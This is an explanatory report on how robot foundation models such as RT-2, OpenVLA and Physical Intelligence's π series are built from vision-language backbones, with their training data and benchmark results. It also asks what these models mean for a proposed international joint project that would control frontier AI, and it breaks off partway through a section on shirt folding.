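# Robotics foundation models built on vision-language backbones, and their place under a joint international AI project

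## Robot models, general-purpose backbones and the joint-project question

A robotics foundation model is a neural network that controls a robot across many tasks in response to ordinary instructions. Developers built most of the leading ones by taking a general-purpose model that could already describe photographs and answer questions about them, and training it further until it produced movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a 2025 review of the field by Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, this became the standard design after Google DeepMind introduced its RT-2 model in 2023.

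In AI governance, several authors have proposed that a single international body develop the most capable general AI while specialised developers continue to work outside it. Robot makers look like specialised developers, but many of them start from the kind of model that such a body would control.

### Vision-language models, weights and backbones

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen table and asked what is beside the cup, it might answer "an apple". It learns to do this from examples, without a hand-written rule for recognizing apples. The model is a very long calculation, and its weights (also called parameters) are the adjustable numbers in it, often several billion. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense. The training program gives the model a picture and some text from the web, compares the model's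 prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. After enough repetitions, the weights encode a great deal about what things look like, what people call them and where they are usually found.

Engineers call this long first stage pretraining. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new data, usually much less of it. The size of either stage is commonly given in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

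When a robotics company builds on a pretrained general model, that model is called the backbone. If the backbone has open weights, anyone can download them, run the model and retrain it, subject to a licence. A hosted backbone stays on its owner's servers, and users send inputs and receive outputs over a network without ever holding the weights. An owner can change the terms of a hosted model or cut off a customer, but has no practical way to recall weights that many companies have already downloaded.

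### From an instruction to a motor command

The older way to make a robot arm put an apple next to a cup is to program the job. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pattern in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot data. Engineers divide the task into fixed stages (detect the target, choose a pose for the gripper, approach, grasp, carry), use geometry to turn each stage's goal into joint angles, and use sensor readings to trigger the next stage. This works well in a tidy workspace, but the robot gets stuck if the apple rolls behind the cup and nobody wrote a stage for that. Each new job also needs its own program.

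Training a robot from demonstrations removes much of the programming, but the robot may still handle only a narrow range of tasks. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) estimates that Diffusion Policy, a popular method for training robot controllers, still needs around a hundred demonstrations for each task.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements, so one network can handle many tasks. Kawaharazuka and colleagues use a fairly strict definition, under which the model must generate the control commands itself. They exclude systems in which a vision-language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills.

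Here is the apple instruction passing through π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, built on a Google VLM called PaliGemma:

1. A camera photographs the table. The VLM's image encoder turns the photograph into lists of numbers that stand for its parts. This ability comes from web data.
2. The software splits "put the apple next to the cup" into word pieces and turns those into lists of numbers as well. The associations of each word come from web data.
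3. The backbone processes picture and sentence together, which ties "apple" to one region of the image, "cup" to another, and "next to" to the empty space beside the cup. This is web data again, and it is where the borrowing pays off most, since the robot's own training may not have included a single apple. Treating the sentence as an order to carry out, and not as a caption, comes from robot data.
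4. Sensors report the robot's joint angles and the state of its gripper. Web pages contain almost nothing of this kind, so the network learns to use the readings from robot data.
5. The action expert, a smaller network attached to the backbone, combines those readings with the backbone's output. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in several rounds into a short sequence of movements, at rates of up to 50 a second. How wide to open the gripper and how fast to lower it are things it learns from robot data.
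6. The arm's motor controllers turn the requested movements into electric current. This is conventional control engineering and uses neither source.

The camera then takes another picture, and the cycle repeats until the apple is in place. RT-2 has no action expert. It outputs movements as tokens, the same units a language model uses for words, but the division of labour is much the same.

The labels on the steps are approximate. Fine-tuning on robot demonstrations often changes the backbone's own weights, which were first set by training on web images. RT-2's developers also mixed web tasks into the robot training, and Kawaharazuka and colleagues credit the combination with strong performance in unfamiliar environments. One therefore cannot cleanly divide a finished VLA into a general part and a robotic part.

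### Why robotics borrows

The web has an enormous number of images of apples and cups, but records that pair a robot's camera images with its motor movements are scarce because somebody has to make them. The standard method is teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task by remote control while it logs data from its cameras and joints. Ye and colleagues point out that every hour of this requires hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene.

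The best-known comparison of web and robot data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a contemporary VLM. The largest robot dataset reported at the time amounted to about one year. The 100,000-year figure comes from a social-media post by a researcher at Physical Intelligence and depends on converting words and images into viewing time, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) gives no ratio but also places web data "several orders of magnitude" ahead. The dataset sizes in the survey by Ye and colleagues are consistent with Goldberg's figure for robot data.

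| Data | Reported amount | In years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and images behind a contemporary VLM (Goldberg) | about 100,000 years of reading and viewing | – |
| AgiBot World Beta, real-robot dataset (Ye and colleagues) | 2,976 hours | 0.34 |
| ABC-130K, real-robot dataset (Ye and colleagues) | 3,591 hours | 0.41 |
| Merged collection from six families of datasets, some of it simulated (Ye and colleagues) | 10,208 hours | 1.2 |

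Total hours overstate how useful some robot data is for training a general robot. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of recordings from package-sorting machines, far more than any dataset in the table, but they only show packages being sorted. A general robot needs data from a variety of tasks, objects and rooms. Covering that variety takes many demonstrations because, according to *Real2Sem2Real*, even hundreds with a single object do not carry over to other objects of the same type. A VLM's training images already include mugs of many shapes, so a developer who fine-tunes one can use demonstrations mainly to teach movement and rely on the backbone for much of the recognition.

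Simulation and online video are cheaper sources of training data than teleoperation, but each has a defect. Simulators produce robot experience at almost no extra cost per hour, and Goldberg grants that this works for robots that walk or fly. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and tiny deformations, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but nobody can yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional video.

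Not everyone accepts that the data shortage will last. The robotics company Generalist announced its GEN-0 model in November 2025 with a post that included the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, claims 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, with over 10,000 more arriving each week. By April 2026, when it announced GEN-1, the company claimed more than half a million hours. GEN-1 bears on the question of borrowing because Generalist says it trained the model from scratch on this data, which comes from devices people wear as they work and includes no robot recordings. The company reports that about one hour of robot data per task was then enough for average success rates of 99% on a set of simple jobs, compared with 19% for models without any pretraining.

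These are a company's own figures for tasks that it chose. If they hold up, they suggest that robots need large-scale pretraining, but not that the data must come from the web. They also weaken the most pessimistic reading of Goldberg's gap, which he reached by assuming that collection would stay at one year of data per year. At 10,000 hours a week, a single company gathers nearly 60 years of data annually. That still leaves a gap of more than a thousandfold, though nobody has established that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg expects end-to-end learning to win eventually but disputes the timetable.

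### The joint project and its exception

The joint project is a proposed international body with exclusive or primary authority to develop frontier general-purpose AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. They write that this "would allow narrow AI models to flourish". *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, outlines a US-led coalition whose members would need approval for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Countries that stayed outside but followed the rules could buy restricted access to hosted models. Scher and colleagues propose a halt to the most dangerous development instead of a joint project, but their draft also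 leaves room for specialised AI. Its technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, and the examples given include self-driving vehicles and medical technology but not robotics.

An exception of this kind sorts AI systems by their purpose. That works for a system that was specialised from the start, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was trained on protein data, not built from a chatbot. A model that folds shirts has an equally narrow purpose, so the exception would treat it the same way. But if it is a VLA of the usual type, its training started from a model that could discuss history and read charts, and its weights may still hold some of that ability.

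Rules based on training size raise a similar problem. The robot maker's own contribution is a fine-tuning run, which may be small enough to fall below any limit. The pretraining run that produced the backbone may be much larger, and someone else carried it out. An exemption for the robot maker does not cover that supplier. If the project's monopoly covers the supplier's run, the robot maker can still operate lawfully but has no lawful source of new backbones.

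### Dependence and the back door

The first of two questions is whether robotics developers would need project-licensed backbones, meaning general models that the joint project supplied to outsiders on conditions. The answer depends on how much a robot gains from a stronger backbone and whether the open weights already in circulation are good enough. A company satisfied with a small model could keep using one it downloaded years earlier.

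The other concern is that an exempted robotics developer, or someone who obtained its models, might gain through robotics the general capability that the project was meant to control. General capability here means ability across unrelated tasks such as writing code, scientific reasoning and planning. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* raises a closely related worry about any regime that forbids only the most dangerous capabilities, which is that third parties could fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one. Robotics also offers a more direct route, because a developer that holds the weights of its backbone already has the general model, no matter how much of that capability the robot version lost in training.

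A backbone can be useful to a robot without being dangerous in other hands. One with a few billion parameters might be all that a robot needs to find the apple and the cup, yet be far too weak at code or science for anyone to bother extracting it. Robotics would then need little from the project, and exempting it would give little away. If robots turn out to need something close to the frontier, robotics would depend on the project, and exempting it would put dangerous capabilities within others' reach. Supplying a hosted model would keep the weights out of robot makers' hands but tie them to the project's servers.

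Generalist trains from scratch on its own recordings, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's backbone. But it describes its goal as "physical AGI", and a regulator would still have to ask what else a model learns when its developer scales up training on physical work far enough.

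## RT-2 and OpenVLA: turning a vision-language model into a robot controller

Google DeepMind's RT-2, released in July 2023, set the pattern for later VLAs. Newer models have overtaken it, but its developers ran experiments that help show how much a robot gains from its backbone, including one that left out the web training altogether. OpenVLA followed in 2024 with the same method and weights that anyone could download.

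### PaLM-E and RT-1

RT-2 grew out of two earlier Google projects. In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) attached image encoders to Google's PaLM language model and trained the combination on robot planning and on ordinary vision and language tasks. The largest version had 562 billion parameters. PaLM-E's output was text. When asked to make cake batter from the ingredients in a picture, it listed steps such as cracking the egg and putting the flour in the bowl. When PaLM-E directed a robot, separate low-level controllers carried out each step, and PaLM-E could revise the plan after seeing a new picture. The controllers limited the system because they had a small set of skills and did not benefit from PaLM-E's web training.

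RT-1 (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) was a low-level controller with only 35 million parameters, trained on about 130,000 demonstrations collected with 13 robots in office kitchens over 17 months. It followed over 700 instructions with a 97% success rate. Its image network had already been trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a ready-made encoder processed the instructions. But RT-1 had no VLM, so its knowledge of how words relate to objects and movements came almost entirely from those demonstrations.

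*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed the division between planner and controller by training the VLM itself to output the kind of low-level commands that RT-1 had produced. One version used PaLI-X, a Google VLM, with 5 or 55 billion parameters, and another used a 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E.

### Movements as tokens

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed list, so RT-2's developers had to write movements as tokens. They described each movement with eight numbers. The first signals whether to continue or stop, the next six give the change in the gripper's position and rotation, and the last gives the gripper's state (Google DeepMind, 2023).

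All of these quantities except the flag are continuous. The developers divided the range of each one into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255, and replaced each measurement with its bin number. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 143 became the token "143". PaLM-E had no such tokens, so the developers reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent the bins.

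In one published example, a version of RT-2 that writes a short plan before moving responded to the command "Bring me a drink" with the plan "pick 7up can", followed by the string "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". The table below converts the string into a movement, assuming that one step can move the gripper up to 50 mm either way along each axis and rotate it up to 30° either way. These limits are illustrative, since the real ones depend on the robot.

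| Quantity | Token | Movement under the assumed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or stop | 1 | flag |
| Position, x | 143 | +6.1 mm |
| Position, y | 129 | +0.6 mm |
| Position, z | 123 | −1.8 mm |
| Rotation about x | 145 | +4.1° |
| Rotation about y | 114 | −3.2° |
| Rotation about z | 115 | −2.9° |
| Gripper extension | 127 | about half of its range |

For the first position, the range runs from −50 to 50 mm, so each of the 256 bins covers about 0.39 mm. The middle of bin 143 is at 143.5 × 100/256 − 50, or about 6.1 mm. Training reverses the conversion. If a human demonstrator moved the gripper 6 mm along that axis, that is 56 mm above the bottom of the range, and 56/100 × 256 = 143.4, so the correct answer is bin 143.

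The model then learns to predict that token exactly as it would the next word of a caption. The training objective only rewards probability placed on the correct token, so a guess of 144 scores no better than a guess of 12. The network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins mean similar movements.

When RT-2 controls a robot, the software sends it the current camera image and asks what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. RT-2 generates the action one token at a time, and the software blocks any token that is not a valid action token.

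This was slow. The 55-billion-parameter version was too big to run on the robot, so Brohan and colleagues ran it on Google's cloud processors and the robots queried it over a network. It produced one to three movements a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five. RT-2 was a hosted model, in the earlier sense, even for its developers' own robots, so a robot can work from a remote backbone if it does not need to react quickly.

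### Training on web and robot data together

A model fine-tuned only on kitchen demonstrations may lose some of what it learned from the web. To limit this, RT-2's developers used co-fine-tuning, which trains the same weights on both the original web data and the robot data, so one example might involve captioning a photograph and the next moving a gripper. Most of the web data came from a set of about a billion image-text pairs, which far outnumbered the roughly 130,000 robot demonstrations. The developers therefore sampled the robot data more often, so that it made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

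### RT-2's results

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on over 200 tasks from the robot data, with objects in new positions, and over 280 tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings. RT-1 was trained on the same robot data. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
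| New objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New surroundings, easy | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New surroundings, hard | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the unfamiliar tests | 32 | 62 | 62 |

On familiar tasks, RT-2 did no better than a network with less than a thousandth of its parameters, so a factory robot that repeats a fixed set of jobs may gain nothing from the VLM. Under unfamiliar conditions, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as the smaller network.

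Controllers that relied less on pretrained models scored far below RT-2 on the unfamiliar tests. Two that used pretrained image networks instead of a full VLM averaged 10% and 12% success. A third, which used a VLM only to mark the target object in the camera image, reached 35%.

A separate set of tests used instructions that depended on knowledge absent from the robot data. The developers gave each model 38 such instructions, five times each:

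- **Symbols:** For commands such as "move apple to 3" or "push coke can on top of heart", the PaLI-X version succeeded 82% of the time, the PaLM-E version 36% and RT-1 16%.
- **Reasoning:** These tasks involved simple arithmetic, logos, healthy snacks, matching colours and instructions in other languages. The scores were 46%, 43% and 16%.
- **People:** The robot had to move a can to a picture of a named celebrity or of, say, a person with glasses. The scores were 53%, 43% and 20%.

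The smaller PaLM-E version did better on arithmetic than the PaLI-X version, at 35% against 25%. The developers attribute this to PaLM-E's training data, since PaLI-X was trained mostly on images. If they are right, a robot's strengths depend partly on its backbone's training data, not just its size.

The RT-2 paper also describes a PaLM-E version trained for a few hundred more steps to write a plan before each movement. It could work out that a rock would serve as an improvised hammer and that a tired person might want an energy drink. These are selected demonstrations without a measured success rate.

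### Removing the web training and changing the size

The developers then varied the PaLI-X version's size and training and repeated the unfamiliar tests.

| Size | Training | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | from scratch, robot data only | 9 |
| 5 billion | pretrained, then robot data only | 42 |
| 5 billion | pretrained, then co-fine-tuned | 44 |
| 55 billion | pretrained, then robot data only | 52 |
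| 55 billion | pretrained, then co-fine-tuned | 63 |

(The last row is the same model as in the earlier table. The paper rounds its average to 62 in one place and 63 in the other.)

The drop to 9% exaggerates the value of web training. RT-1 also had no VLM pretraining but scored 32%, probably because 130,000 demonstrations are enough to train 35 million parameters but not 5 billion. With a pretrained backbone, RT-2 beat RT-1 by 12 points at 5 billion parameters and by about 30 at 55 billion.

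Co-fine-tuning made a clear difference only in the larger model. At 5 billion parameters, it added two points on average and did worse than plain fine-tuning on new backgrounds. Brohan and colleagues give no error bars for these figures and ran each instruction between one and five times, so a two-point difference means little.

The 19-point gain from 5 to 55 billion parameters is the best evidence in RT-2 that robot makers would want large backbones, and so might depend on whoever supplies them. However, the 12-billion PaLM-E version matched the 55-billion PaLI-X version on the same tests. PaLM-E may have had an advantage because its original training included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, although not the movements. In a separate simulated task of pushing blocks around a table, a backbone of just 3 billion parameters reached 90%, compared with 77% for the best earlier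 method. These results suggest that the right training data could make up for a much smaller backbone.

### What RT-2 did not inherit

From web data, RT-2 gained the ability to recognize unfamiliar objects, an understanding of what words refer to and some simple reasoning, but no new physical skills. As Brohan and colleagues had expected, the robot could only apply movements from the demonstrations it was trained on to new objects and purposes. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, using tools and grasping an object by its handle. So the version that chose a rock as a hammer had not been shown to be able to hammer with it.

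In the pushing task, RT-2 could also identify an unfamiliar object correctly and then mishandle it. It found a pen when asked, but the pen rolled off the table because the robot had practised on blocks.

These failures come from the limited variety of the robot data, so a better VLM would not obviously fix them. The developers suggested that the model might learn some of the missing skills from videos of humans.

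### OpenVLA: the same method with open weights

Other researchers could not build directly on RT-2. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that Google never released its training code or weights. RT-2's developers listed the small number of generally available VLMs as a limitation. They hoped for more open models, or for owners of closed models to let customers fine-tune them remotely, which they considered enough to build a VLA.

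*OpenVLA* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and other institutions, describes a robot controller built from existing open models. Its backbone, Prismatic-7B, combines Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model with two open image encoders. SigLIP captures what is in an image, and DINOv2 captures finer spatial detail.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project involving 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot. The collection kept growing, and OpenVLA's developers selected 970,000 demonstrations from it.

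OpenVLA kept RT-2's action tokens but improved how the bins were set. RT-2's bins stretched from the smallest to the largest movement in the data, so a single violent jerk could widen every bin and make the robot's normal movements coarser. OpenVLA's bins cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, which excludes such outliers. Its developers also dropped co-fine-tuning and trained on robot data alone, which affected the model's language ability, as discussed in a later section.

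Training OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 Nvidia A100 processors, or 21,500 processor-hours. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second in this kind of work, so the run used no more than about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The approval threshold in Forethought's outline of a joint project is about 40,000 times higher.

Adapting the finished model takes much less compute than training it. With low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the developers adapted OpenVLA to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on a single A100. Its success rate was 68%, compared with 70% when they retrained every weight. A compressed copy needs 7 GB of memory, so it fits on a consumer graphics card.

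### OpenVLA against RT-2-X

The developers compared OpenVLA with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 that Google trained on part of the same shared collection. They also tested RT-1-X and Octo, two much smaller models without a VLM backbone. Success rates are again in percent.

| Robot | Trials per model | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 170 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 50.6 | 70.6 |
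| Google's mobile robot | 60 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 78.3 | 85.0 |

OpenVLA was clearly ahead on the first robot, but the margins of error overlapped on the second. Over all 29 tasks, it led by 16.5 points with about an eighth of the parameters.

This does not show that a 7-billion-parameter backbone is as good as one with 55 billion, because OpenVLA was trained on nearly three times as many robot demonstrations as RT-2-X, and cleaner ones. In one important dataset, every recording began with a movement of zero in all directions. Models trained on these recordings learned to predict zeros and froze mid-task. OpenVLA's developers deleted those first steps before training. They could not retrain RT-2-X, so they used its second most likely movement every time, but they believe it still performed below its potential.

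OpenVLA's experiments suggest how much the robot data mattered. When the developers trained the same backbone on only one of the datasets, success on eight of the WidowX tasks fell from 76% to 46%. That 30-point drop is larger than OpenVLA's lead over RT-2-X on the same robot.

On the WidowX arm, RT-2-X scored 15.5 out of 40 on tasks involving unfamiliar objects and concepts, where its larger backbone should have helped, and OpenVLA scored 14.5. The developers attributed RT-2-X's lead to its larger-scale web training and to co-fine-tuning, but the lead amounts to a single success.

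*OpenVLA* also tests how much the backbone contributes without the robot training. The developers fine-tuned Prismatic-7B, a VLM that had not been trained on robot data, on between 10 and 150 demonstrations of each new task. They used the same demonstrations to train Diffusion Policy from scratch. The VLM did better when the robot had to find the right object among several. It knocked over the named object 75% of the time, compared with 33% for Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy did better when there was a single instruction and the difficulty lay in the movement. Under familiar conditions, it poured corn into a pot in every trial, while the VLM succeeded in 10%. Across all the tasks on that robot, the VLM averaged 43% and Diffusion Policy 49%, while the full OpenVLA, which had already been trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, reached 67%. A general backbone was therefore of little use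 to a robot maker without a large stock of robot data.

### What this implies for dependence on a supplier

In 2024, OpenVLA matched or beat a robot controller from one of the richest AI companies, using a modest open model as its backbone and a shared dataset for training. Its developers did not need a frontier laboratory to supply the backbone. Because the comparison is with a 2023 model, it cannot settle whether a robot built on the best backbones of 2026 would outperform one built on a modest open model.

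The OpenVLA team's experience with RT-2-X also shows the disadvantages of a hosted model. Google gave them early access over a network, so they could send the model images and receive movements, but they could not correct the fault in its training data. They also had to leave it out of their tests on new robots because the service did not allow fine-tuning. If a joint project offered a backbone on those terms, robotics companies could run it but could not turn it into a controller for their own machines.

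OpenVLA still depended on models that other companies had already released, though it did not need their continuing help. Its developers released their own code, data and weights, but the companies behind Llama 2 and the two image encoders had published only the weights, so nobody outside those companies could repeat the pretraining from what they released. Meta's licence also carries over. According to the model card for *tt openvla*, a third-party adaptation, the code is under the permissive MIT licence, but anyone who uses the weights must also follow Meta's terms for Llama.

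Released weights can stay useful for years. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) used OpenVLA as its starting model because it took little compute to run, even though OpenVLA was nearly two years old.

OpenVLA's main technical weakness was speed. It produced about six movements a second on a good consumer graphics card, while some two-armed robots need 50. It also usually succeeded less than 90% of the time. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that a later fine-tuning recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, improved both its speed and its success rate. Newer models such as π0 replaced token-by-token control with an action expert.

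## Physical Intelligence's π models: a robotics company building on downloaded weights

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, builds its π models on downloaded VLMs, as OpenVLA did. But it has far more robot data of its own, and its models use a faster method to generate movements. The π series shows how far a well-funded robotics company can get without pretraining its own backbone.

### Four models and their backbones

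| Model | Announced | Backbone | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | action expert |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | PaliGemma | works in unfamiliar homes |
| π0.6 | November 2025 | probably Gemma 3, 4 billion | a version, π*0.6, that improves through practice |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | Gemma 3, 4 billion | much more detailed prompts |

PaliGemma and Gemma 3 both come from Google. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) write that they chose PaliGemma for convenience and because a small model can react quickly, and that any pretrained VLM would fit their design. They trained it on about 10,000 hours of the company's own demonstrations, covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, plus all of Open X-Embodiment. *π0.5* (2025) describes a successor with the same backbone. The company probably moved to Gemma 3 with π0.6, since π0.7 uses Gemma 3 and its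 developers describe it as an extension of the π0.6 architecture.

In late October 2026, π0.7 was still the newest numbered model in the list of releases on Physical Intelligence's home page. The company may already have an unnumbered successor. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced the beta of a remote-access service that month, offers outside developers the company's "latest models" without naming them.

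### Flow matching

The action expert in π0 produces a chunk of 50 future movements at once, rather than generating them token by token. For a robot that makes 50 movements a second, that is one second of motion. The action expert uses flow matching, which is related to the diffusion methods behind many image generators. The software starts with random numbers and adjusts them in a few small steps towards a sensible movement, and the network learns which way to adjust them.

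Call a demonstrated chunk A and a set of random numbers of the same size ε. During training, the program blends the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The direction from the noise to the demonstration is A − ε. The network v receives the blend, the value of τ and an observation o (camera images, instruction and joint angles), and training reduces the average of

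‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted direction and the true one. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but the formula they use to generate movements requires the opposite sign.)

One number in the chunk might be the position of one joint, with a demonstrated value of 0.6 on some normalised scale and a random draw of −1.4. The true direction is 0.6 − (−1.4) = 2. At τ = 0.25 the blend is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−1.4) = −0.9, and for this input the network should output 2. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration, so the software draws a random number, gets a direction from the network, adds a tenth of it to the number and repeats. If the draw is −1.4 and the network outputs 2 every time, the value climbs to −1.2, then −1.0, and reaches 0.6 after ten steps.

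Training the network to output 0.6 directly can fail because demonstrators differ. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises the squared error of a single answer learns the average path, which goes through the cup. With flow matching, some random starting points lead left and others lead right.

The method is also fast because the backbone processes the images and the instruction once per chunk. The software stores the result, so only the small action expert runs ten times.

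### FAST tokens

In January 2025, the company returned to tokens because models that predict tokens learn more quickly. RT-2's scheme would be wasteful for chunks, since 50 movements of seven numbers each take 350 tokens.

The company's alternative, FAST, compresses the chunk first. It applies a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, which rewrites the 50 successive values of each joint as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth reach consists almost entirely of slow waves, so most of the numbers round to zero. Byte-pair encoding, which language models use to give common words their own tokens, then replaces frequent combinations of numbers with single tokens. Physical Intelligence claims that FAST let it train general robot models five times faster than before.

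The resulting model, π0-FAST, was slow to run because it still generated its tokens one after another. It took about 750 milliseconds on a good consumer graphics card to compute one second of movement. It could therefore update its planned movements 1.3 times a second, compared with about ten times for π0, and it did worse on delicate or fast-moving tasks.

### Knowledge insulation

These figures come from Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. Driess had also led the work on PaLM-E. The team wanted to combine π0's speed with π0-FAST's quick learning, and to fix a problem with π0's understanding of language. In one test, they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of trash instead.

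They suspected that the action expert was the cause. Training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These quantities, called gradients, flow from π0's action expert back into the backbone. The expert's weights start as random numbers, so its early gradients carry little useful information, but they still alter the backbone weights that encode knowledge such as what a spoon is.

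When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the expert, the success rate was 0%. The VLM had never been trained on robot data, and its internal representation of a scene left out what the expert needed.

Their solution was to let the backbone change, but only in response to better signals:

1. The backbone learns to predict the robot's movements as FAST tokens, by ordinary next-token prediction.
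2. It also continues to train on general image-and-text data and on written robot plans, which is RT-2's co-fine-tuning again.
3. The action expert learns by flow matching from the backbone's internal values, and the software blocks its gradients from reaching the backbone.

Training minimises the sum of the next-token error and the flow-matching error, with a constant that sets the balance between them. After training, the robot uses only the action expert to generate its movements, and the FAST tokens are no longer needed.

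Driess and colleagues tested the recipe on the π0 architecture. They used two public benchmarks and long household tasks on real robots, with some tasks set in rooms absent from the training data. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) compares the three designs roughly as follows.

| Model | Training | Keeps the VLM's knowledge | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
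| π0 | slow | worse | fast |
| π0-FAST | fast | better | slow |
| π0.5 with insulation | fast | better | fast |

In the spoon test, the insulated model put the spoon in the bin.

The frozen-backbone result matters if a joint project ever supplies backbones, because the supplier might let robot makers read a model's internal values but not change its weights. In this experiment, a robot built that way could not do the task at all. The supplier could perhaps avoid this problem by including robot data in its own pretraining, which the makers of these VLMs had not done.

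### What π0.7 consists of

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three networks, two of which start from Google's Gemma 3 and one from a Chinese image model.

The VLA itself has about 5 billion parameters, with 4 billion in the Gemma 3 backbone, including a 400-million-parameter image encoder, and 860 million in the action expert, which started from random weights. A second network, the high-level policy, also derives from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and breaks a task into written steps such as "open the fridge door". The third network, which Ai and colleagues call a lightweight world model, generates images of how the scene should look once the robot has completed the current step. They built it from BAGEL, a model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that understands, edits and generates images. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the VLA.

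Suppose the task is to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The high-level policy outputs the step "open the air fryer". The world model takes the current camera images and generates images of the same kitchen with the drawer open, from up to three viewpoints. The VLA receives the step, the generated images, the current camera images and a few seconds of visual memory, and generates 50 movements. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the VLA generates another 50. The world model generates new images every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.

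This requires powerful hardware. The VLA takes 38 to 127 milliseconds per chunk on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The world model takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, while the robot keeps moving.

The prompts are also new. Earlier π models learned from a recording and a short description of the task. For π0.7, the developers added labels for how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. This let them train on failures and clumsy attempts, which they would otherwise have thrown away. At run time they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

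To test whether the labels helped, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on laundry folding. They used the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the human demonstrations, each with and without labels. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels the robot kept improving.

### Matching the specialists

Developers usually get the best results on a difficult task by fine-tuning a model for that task alone. Physical Intelligence had done this with π*0.6, training separate versions to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through practice and feedback.

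Ai and colleagues compared these specialists with a single π0.7 model that had no task-specific training. It roughly matched their success rates on every task and completed more attempts per hour at box building and the hardest kind of laundry. It also came close to another set of specialists at jobs such as peeling vegetables and replacing a trash bag.

However, the generalist's training data included recordings of the specialist π*0.6 models at work, so this was partly distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. When the developers left out all recordings of robots acting on their own, performance fell on every task they checked, most of all in speed. A company that wanted to reproduce π0.7 would therefore need several generations of its own robots' practice as well as Gemma 3 and human demonstrations.

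### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

In the best-controlled test of generalisation, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial arms that people find hard to steer precisely. The company had no folding data from the UR5e pair and had collected most of its folding data on a smaller, lighter two-armed robot.

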